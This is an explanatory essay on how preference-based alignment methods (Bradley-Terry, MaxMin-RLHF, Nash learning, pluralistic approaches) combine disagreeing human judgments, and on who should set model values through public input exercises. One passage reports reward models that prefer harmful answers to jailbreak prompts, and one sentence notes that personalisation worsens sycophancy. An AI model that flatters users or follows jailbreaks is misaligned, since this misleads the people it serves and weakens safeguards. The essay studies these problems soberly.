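*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests the standard training formula against two requirements. Pareto optimality means that if everybody ranks one answer above another, the reward model must too. Pairwise majority consistency means that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the reward model must produce that ranking. In the 55-to-45 example, that ranking is A, B, C, but pooled training puts B first, so it fails the majority requirement.

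It still passes Pareto optimality there, because everybody prefers B to C and B scores higher. But this depends on the reward model being able to give each answer any score. Ge and colleagues studied a more restricted reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. They assumed that each person ranks all the answers using their own weights. Here, the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses can fail both requirements, so even when everyone prefers one answer to another, the trained reward model can score it lower.

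For example, suppose the features are jokes and sources. Most raters like jokes but care far more about sources, and the rest dislike jokes and ignore sources. All of them would then prefer a version of an answer with slightly fewer jokes and slightly better sources. But if jokes alone can explain most of the other comparisons in the data, the fitted reward model gives sources almost no weight. It gives jokes a positive weight because most raters like them, so it gives a lower score to the version that everybody prefers.

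Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both requirements. It follows Copeland's rule as closely as the features allow, but never overrules a unanimous preference. However, it requires data on which answer the majority prefers in every pair, and whether everyone agrees. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) obtains similar guarantees with linear programming.

Ge and colleagues stress that these results are theoretical. Their analysis holds the reward model's features fixed, whereas real reward models usually learn them during training. It is unknown how often real reward models contradict a unanimous preference.

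### How much benefit a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far the trained policy's average benefit to people can fall short of the best possible average. They call the worst-case ratio of the best possible average to the policy's average "distortion". A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means people might get only a third of the benefit they could have had.

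They assume that data is unlimited, that each answer gives each person a benefit u between 0 and 1, and that a person picks answer A over answer B with probability σ(k(u(A) − u(B))), where σ is the logistic function. The number k, which is the same for everyone, measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. If k is 5, someone who gets a benefit of 1 from A and 0 from B picks A more than 99% of the time.

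Some loss is unavoidable when each person makes only one comparison. Suppose k is 5 and a fifth of people get a benefit of 1 from A and nothing from any other answer. Everyone else gets nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the other answers. The minority picks A almost every time and the majority picks it about 38% of the time, so A wins about half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers are also even. The labels therefore make all the answers look equally good, although A gives an average benefit of 0.20 and the others only 0.08.

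Gölz and colleagues turned this kind of case into a lower limit for every method that gets one comparison per person:

distortion ≥ (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

This is about 2.5 when k is 5. The bound holds only when there are many possible answers, since a method could otherwise find the best one fairly often by guessing.

Pooled training does worse than this limit. Without a constraint keeping the policy close to the starting model, its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or 6.4 when k is 5. With a constraint on the KL divergence, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with k.

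The exponential result comes from a mismatch in the data. Suppose raters mostly compare A and B with a third answer, C, which the starting model almost never writes. The reward model then fits the comparisons with C at the expense of those between A and B. But the constraint keeps the policy from giving C often, so the policy mostly chooses between A and B, which the reward model may rank in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can get when the compared answers come from the starting model, which is closer to common practice. The result is therefore mainly a reason to avoid labels collected on another model's answers, which Lambert also advises for other reasons.

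### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer who worries about minorities can keep the groups' scores separate. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the policy to raise the score of whichever group does worst:

maximise min over groups g of E[r_g(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r_g is the reward model for group g. The Pell Grant would do well under this rule, because low-income students lose most from its omission.

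The drawback is that a small gain for one group can outweigh a large loss for everyone else. Suppose 90% of users get 0.9 from answer A and 0.5 from answer B, while the other 10% get 0.2 and 0.3. The average is 0.83 for A and 0.48 for B, but the rule selects B. Compared with A, B gives each user in the minority 0.1 more and everyone else 0.4 less.

A limit on harm is a milder version of the worst-off rule. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximise average benefit while keeping every person or group at or above a set minimum. With a minimum of 0.2, the policy could give A. Setting the minimum as high as possible gives the worst-off rule. The method assumes that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of known features and that the developer has estimated everyone's weights.

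Both approaches also require comparing benefits between people, which ordinary preference labels do not allow. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so which group counts as worst off would be arbitrary. Wojtowicz and colleagues set the zero at the benefit a person would get if the model chose between two options at random. This is sensible, but the developer still has to assume that one point represents the same benefit for everybody.

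### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and training minimises

−log Φ((μ(winner) − μ(loser)) / √(s(winner)² + s(loser)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A polarising answer should get a large s and an answer with broad support a small one, even if their means are equal.

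They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model's training data did not record which standard each rater had used. They then used the model to score pairs of answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to break its rules), one safe and one harmful. In the table, "cautious" means ranking answers by the score at the bottom 1% of the predicted range.

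| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Full distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Full distribution, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread of scores made the reward model worse at resisting jailbreaks until the researchers also ranked answers cautiously. The spread shows where raters disagree, but a developer still needs a rule for handling that disagreement. Caution is a good rule for instructions on making a weapon, but on abortion, where almost any substantive answer is polarising, it would push the model towards saying as little as possible. The hidden difference in this experiment was also unusually clear-cut because it came from two sets of written instructions rather than from people's own values.

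### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

A single score per answer cannot represent a cycle like the one among the 23 voters. Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which instead uses the probability that people prefer one answer to another and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Such a policy is equivalent to the best strategy in a game where two players each pick an answer, and the player whose answer more people prefer wins the margin in points from the other. For example, if 60% prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other, the winner gains 20 points.

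The method matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries when there is no limit on how far the policy can move. For the 23 voters, the winning strategy gives B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. The 55-to-45 example has no cycle, so the strategy gives A every time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) favours such rules because ordinary RLHF can fail to choose an answer that a majority ranks first.

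Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning reaches their lower limit on distortion, with or without the KL constraint, so no method that gets one comparison per person can do better in the worst case.

That guarantee covers only the average person. In the 55-to-45 example, Nash learning gives 45% of people their last choice every time, whereas the Borda count gives everyone their first or second. When there is a cycle, users may also get different answers to the same question by chance. The developer loses the convenience of a score that measures how good an answer is on its own.

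### Different answers for different people

If users want different things, a developer can also have the model give them different answers. Suppose half of users get a benefit of 1 only from answer A, and the other half only from answer B. Any policy that treats all users the same gives an average benefit of 0.5, but a model with information about which user it is answering can reach 1.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups of users. Training a separate model for each group fails when groups overlap, since a user can be a woman, German and over 60 but gets only one answer. Their method trains one policy that takes all of a user's groups into account, using one comparison per user. Under the assumptions of Gölz and colleagues, every group gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives to the population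 as a whole. Adding groups requires little extra data, but halving the size of the smallest group roughly doubles the number of users the developer needs.

In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Coffee is a favourable case because each person can have the one they prefer. But a user's favourite joke about another religion can hurt people outside the conversation, and a system that allocates donated kidneys cannot give every patient their preferred allocation.

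The method also requires data on which groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use, and those groups have to predict what people want. Brodkey and colleagues show that if the groups don't predict this, the worst case is no better than before. Gender might add little, for example, since the women in Ali and colleagues' study disagreed with one another about as much as the men did. Personalisation can also make sycophancy worse, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when they gave models a profile of the user.

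### Several acceptable answers, one label

All of these rules start from people's preferences between answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that this format can create a conflict. Asked when Malaysia became independent, one person may say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another may say 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. Each might accept the other's answer, but a comparison makes them choose one of the two.

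Chua and colleagues let 20 Malaysians mark any number of answers as acceptable. Each of the 107 prompts had three answers, which three people judged. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three people. They conclude that picking a single winner discards answers that reflect other legitimate points of view.

The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks because it mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers. They accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted that share at random, with no shared point of view, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two answers with majority support. The researchers also did not train a reward model, which could have given two acceptable answers nearly equal scores.

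Acceptability ratings still have an advantage over pooled comparisons. If 60% of people slightly prefer 1957 to another date but nearly everybody accepts both, pooled comparisons can train a model to answer 1957 in 98% of cases. Acceptability ratings would show that the disagreement is minor. Conitzer and colleagues suggest voting rules that select several answers, which a model could then present together.

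### Raters who vote strategically

The examples so far assume that everyone reports their real preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can gain by lying under the Borda count. In the 55-to-45 example, A's supporters lose because they honestly rank B second. If 36 of the 55 picked C whenever they compared it with B, B would fall from 145 points to 109, C would rise to 81, and A would win with 110.

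Wojtowicz and colleagues look for rules under which lying never helps. One is to pick a person at random and follow their preferences, which in the example gives A 55% of the time and B 45%. Exaggerating doesn't help, because a person's report counts only if they are picked, and then they get what they want by being honest. Another is to hold a separate vote on each choice the model might face and count only which option each person prefers. Both rules also respect unanimity. The proofs assume that benefits are weighted sums of known features and that people care about their expected benefit.

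Neither rule allows for compromise or accounts for strength of feeling. Picking a person at random would never select an answer that everybody ranked second, even if each first choice was deeply unpopular with everyone else. A separate vote on each choice would leave out the Pell Grant again, because a mild preference would count as much as a desperate need.

None of this work shows that raters behave strategically. A paid rater usually has little to gain, doesn't know how colleagues voted, and may never use the model. Users who rate answers in a public product have more reason to vote strategically, especially if they organise. Paid raters are more likely to distort the results by choosing what their employer seems to want, since OpenAI hired people partly for agreeing with its researchers. A rule that protects against strategic voting would not prevent this.

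### Disagreements about facts

Votes suit disagreements about values better than disagreements about facts. No reference work can settle whether an assistant should joke about religion, and the people affected have a claim to be heard even if they are in the minority. Votes on whether coughing can stop a heart attack matter only as evidence, and a medical source is usually better evidence.

Voting can still help with facts. Conitzer and colleagues expect broader input to make feedback on truthfulness more accurate, because different people are less likely to overlook the same thing. But adding raters to a vote helps only if they are usually right and make their mistakes independently.

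Rules designed to be fair to people can work particularly badly for factual questions. A rule that protects the worst-off group would give weight to a myth because one group dislikes the correction, and separate models could give each group its own version of the truth. It is therefore better to check factual claims first and use votes for what remains. Sorting the questions takes some care, because some disagreements that look factual are about what the question means. People give different dates for Malaysia's independence, for example, because they have different countries in mind, and an answer can explain both dates without a vote.

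## Whose judgments should count

Somebody has to decide whose judgments about values to collect before anyone can combine them. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) is an OpenAI study in which members of the public wrote criteria for good answers. In one of its prompts, a parent asks a chatbot for help in talking to their child about "our beliefs on being gay", without saying what those beliefs are. People who disagree about whose judgments should count would train the model to answer this parent differently.

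### Seven views and one parent

The parent wrote the prompt, so one view is that the parent's wishes come first. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) introduces a new version of the company's document on how its models should behave, and promises customisation while keeping guardrails against real harm. Kirk and colleagues call a similar idea "personalisation within bounds". As Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale explain it, people may adjust a model to their liking as long as the model doesn't break certain community rules. A religious parent and a secular one would each get help putting their own beliefs into words. But the child also has a stake in the conversation and had no say in the prompt. Defenders can reply that the limits are there to protect the child, and could rule out a script that threatens a gay child. That seems right, but somebody other than the user then has to set them.

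The public could set the rules for how models behave. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) start from what they call a growing consensus that developers should not be the only ones who decide this. The people OpenAI surveyed wanted the model to encourage a parent to express unconditional love and to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones.

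Another public might have wanted the opposite. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, cite surveys in which majorities across much of the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa reject homosexuality, and estimate that well over two billion adults live in countries with such majorities. Supporters of public input can answer that rights can limit what a public vote decides, as they do in many democracies, and that the usual alternative is a smaller group that nobody elected. Kazeev and Phan themselves point out that "aggregate preference" has in practice meant the preferences of whoever happened to be sampled within the annotation budget.

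The child has more at stake than any survey participant. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a way to write principles for national AI models, with Denmark as their example. They adopt the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that a norm is legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for community assemblies, similarly wants everyone affected by a community's decisions about AI to inform those decisions. But a chatbot used worldwide affects nearly everyone. The idea becomes more workable if developers apply it rule by rule. Gay adults who remember such a conversation with their own parents could contribute a lot to the rule for this prompt, but they have no special claim to decide how the model answers tax questions.

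Child psychologists probably know more than most parents about how these conversations affect children. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, criticise developers for relying on crowdworkers to judge harm when they may not know the research on it. One objection is that knowing what distresses a child gives a psychologist no authority over a family's religion. People who favour experts can accept this and consult the experts only about consequences, although consequences and values aren't always easy to separate.

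In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that alignment means matching preferences, and propose standards negotiated among all the relevant stakeholders. For example, religious parents, secular parents and gay people might all accept, for different reasons, a rule that the model helps parents explain their beliefs but never helps them shame a child. Kazeev and Phan worry that a negotiation among people with bad values may end up endorsing those values. One reply is that every party has to accept the standard, and people who would suffer under caste segregation have every reason to reject a standard that allows it. However, this protects them only if they can bear the consequences of refusing. The model also has to do something while the parties are still negotiating.

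Kazeev and Phan would rather have fixed constraints that no majority can override. Their objective for a model is competence, which they define as solving the user's actual problem, and their constraints are factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A model may not violate a constraint to get a better result. For example, it may not exaggerate how well a drug works, even if that would get more patients to take it. Within these constraints, it can adapt to local values.

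One objection is that this floor is itself a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but reply that each part can be checked against something other than opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the model itself holds to be true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

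This is a good reply for accuracy, but the floor helps much less with fairness because it does not include equality. Kazeev and Phan list gender roles among the values that have no external benchmark. They report that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity and that over 130 jurisdictions allow parents to hit their children at home. A model could therefore help a parent punish a gay child without stating a falsehood or breaking a local law. Kazeev and Phan could call this advice incompetent because it harms the child, but they let the user's goal determine which outcomes count. They also keep separate safety boundaries for lawful but harmful outputs. Those boundaries would protect the child, but they leave open who should draw them, which the floor was supposed to settle.

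The remaining view is that a model should keep several legitimate answers. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways to do this: a model can present the range of reasonable views (Overton pluralism), adopt whichever perspective it is asked to (steerable pluralism), or give different answers in proportion to how many people in a population hold them (distributional pluralism). In CoVal, the reasoning version of GPT-5 came close to Overton pluralism. It offered sample wording for an affirming parent and for a traditionally religious one, and advised both to lead with love.

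Kazeev and Phan object that a system that faithfully represents every group's views on women or outsiders "gives bias a menu". But they acknowledge that Sorensen and colleagues also exclude hateful and unreasonable answers. So both sides want limits as well as variety, and they disagree mostly about which should come first and who decides what is reasonable.

Beltoft and colleagues count a rule as contested only if the disagreement persists after informed discussion, belongs to a recognisable group rather than scattered individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The constitution then records the minority's wording beside the majority's, with equal standing. They compare this to dissenting opinions in constitutional courts, which later majorities sometimes adopt. The three-part test is useful because it keeps factual errors from qualifying as minority viewpoints. However, a committee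 still has to apply it, and a prejudice held by a well-organised group could pass it.

### Different judges for different qualities

These views conflict less if they apply to different questions. Judging truth seems to require people who know the subject. People who would suffer from unfair treatment have a strong claim to judge fairness, and people who have to use an explanation are well placed to judge whether it works. Each of these choices of judge has problems in contested cases.

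In the case of truthfulness, suppose a user with chronic fatigue syndrome asks whether a programme of gradually increasing exercise will help. In 2007 NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for England, recommended such programmes for people with mild or moderate illness. Many patients reported that the exercise made them worse. In 2021 NICE reviewed the evidence again and told doctors not to offer programmes with fixed increases in exercise. Several doctors' professional bodies objected.

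A developer who had consulted only leading specialists in 2010 might well have trained a model to recommend the exercise. Anyone competent to judge whether it works needed patients' reports as evidence about harm, though that doesn't mean patients should have voted on the question. Competence here has to mean knowing the relevant evidence, which a job title doesn't guarantee. The user's question also includes a value judgment about how much risk of a relapse is worth taking for a possible improvement, and that decision belongs to the patient. A good answer would explain the dispute, report the current guideline and leave the choice to the user.

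Another prompt from Hitzig and colleagues illustrates the problem for fairness. It asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Participants favoured both an answer that kept to the advantages, without moral commentary, and one that pointed out patriarchal power dynamics. Women in polygynous households have much more at stake than a typical survey participant, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it sought them out.

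Asking women in polygynous marriages would help, since they could identify which descriptions are demeaning or wrong, but they probably would not all agree. A first wife and a third wife may have different interests, and a woman with few alternatives may defend the arrangement because, as Gabriel argues, people adapt their wishes to their circumstances. Husbands are affected too, and may benefit from the arrangement in ways that harm their wives. Developers should therefore listen to everyone affected, but they still have to give more weight to those who are harmed. Whether polygyny raises household income is a question for people who have studied it.

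Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan applicant and gives her irregular income as the reason. She is the best judge of whether she understands this explanation and knows what to change, but she can't tell whether her postcode was the real reason. Finding that out requires testing the model's behaviour. Participants in a study by Palod and colleagues gave high ratings to explanations that a different model had written after the fact, so a reader's satisfaction is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

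The applicant may also want to see every factor in the decision, while the bank may fear that a full list would help people game the system. A regulator looking for discrimination needs details that may not matter to either of them. The three could reasonably get different explanations, as long as each passes the same check against the model's behaviour. Users can then decide what an explanation has to help them do, while testers check whether it is faithful.

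Splitting a question up like this gives power to whoever does the splitting. If a developer classifies the Senegal prompt as economics, for instance, the women may never be consulted.

### What happened when developers asked the public

Developers have tried asking the public directly. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence AI, used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's preferences with the company's Model Spec. CoVal followed in January 2026 and analysed criteria that the 2025 participants had written.

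| | Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Collective alignment, 2025 | CoVal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | About 1,000 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, all able to read English | The 2025 participants, plus 297 new people who helped test the results |
| What they did | Voted on rules and proposed new ones | Ranked four answers to each prompt and gave reasons | Rated criteria for a good answer and wrote their own |
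| How this became rules | The organisers combined submissions into a constitution | Researchers and a model inferred changes to the Model Spec | Models and human reviewers reduced the criteria to about four per prompt |
| What changed | A model trained for the experiment | The text of the Model Spec | No reported change to a model; the criteria scored existing ones |
| Who had the final say | The organisers | OpenAI's internal review | OpenAI, which designed the scoring |

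The 2023 exercise gave participants the most freedom, because they could add rules that nobody at Anthropic had thought of. According to Ben's Bites' *What if normal people define the rules for AI*, the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about 50% and focused more on encouraging good behaviour than on avoiding bad behaviour. The organisers left out some statements that lacked consensus or that they considered problematic.

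Huang and colleagues found that the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on other tasks. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, describes this result as pointing towards more democratic alignment. The result answers the worry that public input would make a model worse, but it is weak evidence of legitimacy, because a constitution that Americans chose in the same way would represent them just as well even if the resulting model scored badly. The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

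OpenAI did not ask its participants to read the Model Spec. It had GPT-5 rank the same answers according to the Spec, and found that the participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. GPT-5 had already learned from human preferences, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what GPT-5 learned from people rather than what the Spec says. OpenAI also chose the prompts and generated the answers, so participants could not raise subjects that the company had left out.

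OpenAI adopted some of the changes inferred from the rankings, postponed others and rejected some on principle or because they were not feasible. It said it was less likely to adopt changes to the highest-level rules. Some of this caution is reasonable, because someone who approves of one tailored political message may not have considered what happens when a model writes millions of them. But OpenAI could have explained this to the participants and asked them again. It also did not check the final proposals with them, which it lists among the study's limitations.

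CoVal makes people's reasons easier to inspect, but its criteria predict a group's preferences better than an individual's. When Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to score new answers, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores matched the group's overall ranking on about 75% of pairs.

Condensing the criteria can also hide disagreement. Under the short list for the parent's prompt, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions and affirm that same-sex relationships are morally legitimate. The researchers intended the selected criteria to be compatible, and they scored GPT-5 as meeting both. Many religious parents would say the second criterion is an opinion. Hitzig and colleagues do warn that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among their participants.

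### What would make the result legitimate

In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation by how much power they give citizens. She placed consultation without a duty to act on the answers in the middle of the ranking, among the forms she called tokenism. All three exercises belong there. Beltoft and colleagues argue that such input can still be useful, for instance to reveal where a model's behaviour departs from its stated values, as long as nobody confuses it with binding authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that mechanisms like collective alignment help "keep humanity in control" of AI behaviour, which is a strong claim to make about a survey whose results the company was free to reject.

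One argument for leaving the final say with developers is that those who deploy an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment, as Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021 (cited by Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues). A company that trained a model on a harmful rule could hardly excuse itself by saying that a survey had chosen it. But Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials make these decisions without political accountability, and asks for governance that is representative, transparent and accountable. Publishing principles helps only with transparency. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes Anthropic's description of Claude's 79-page constitution as an account of "Anthropic's intentions". This description is open about whose intentions they are, but people who disagree with them have no vote on them.

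Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a randomly selected council of 100 Americans who would receive three months of training and then choose three model constitutions from a pool of submissions. Developers would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts that require it, and because these contracts are lucrative, citizens would have real leverage. However, experts from government and industry would prepare the training materials, which would give them considerable influence over the council.

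A council's composition matters at least as much as its powers. Beltoft and colleagues simulated a 50-seat committee that votes on rules proposed by 1,000 citizens. With half the seats reserved for developers, the process withstood the most damaging attack even when 55% of citizens were malicious. When developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer and at least three-quarters of citizens were malicious, the rules at the end of a typical run were almost all harmful. The protection came largely from the developers, and Beltoft and colleagues assumed that all of them were honest, so the result is no use to anyone who doubts that developers can be trusted. They also gave each rule a fixed label of harmful or harmless, which real committees would argue about.

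A further problem with national bodies is that people in other countries use the same products. Frazier hopes that companies and other users will prefer models that meet the council's standard, which would extend its influence beyond government. That influence could also reach users in Kenya or Brazil, who would have no seat on the council. OpenAI's 2025 exercise was broader, but about a third of its participants lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population. With national models, such as the one Beltoft and colleagues envisage for Denmark, the people voting on the rules would more closely match the people using the model. But a national majority could then write rules about its own minorities, who would need some protection that the majority cannot remove by vote.

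Even a perfect sample of users would leave out many of the people affected. A job applicant may never open a chatbot, but an employer can still use a model to reject her. She hasn't meaningfully consented to the model's rules, and she can't switch to a competing model because the employer makes that choice. Users have slightly more choice, although accepting terms of service is weak evidence that someone agrees with a model's values. The case for giving people a voice and a way to challenge decisions is strongest where they can neither refuse a model nor switch to another.

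The choice of question may matter more than any of this. The question in all three exercises was how a model should behave, not whether a company should build or release it. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly to address how fast development should go. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and governments. Somebody would still have to convene that assembly and decide its first agenda, and they couldn't have a mandate from a procedure that didn't exist yet. Beltoft and colleagues cite the political theorist Jon Elster, who found the same problem in the making of national constitutions.

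They conclude that developers should start anyway and be open about who designed the process. That seems better than waiting, since developers will keep training models on somebody's values in the meantime. A first agenda also does less damage if participants can change it. Polis let participants add their own rules. A later exercise could also let them add questions and show them the final text before anyone trains a model on it.
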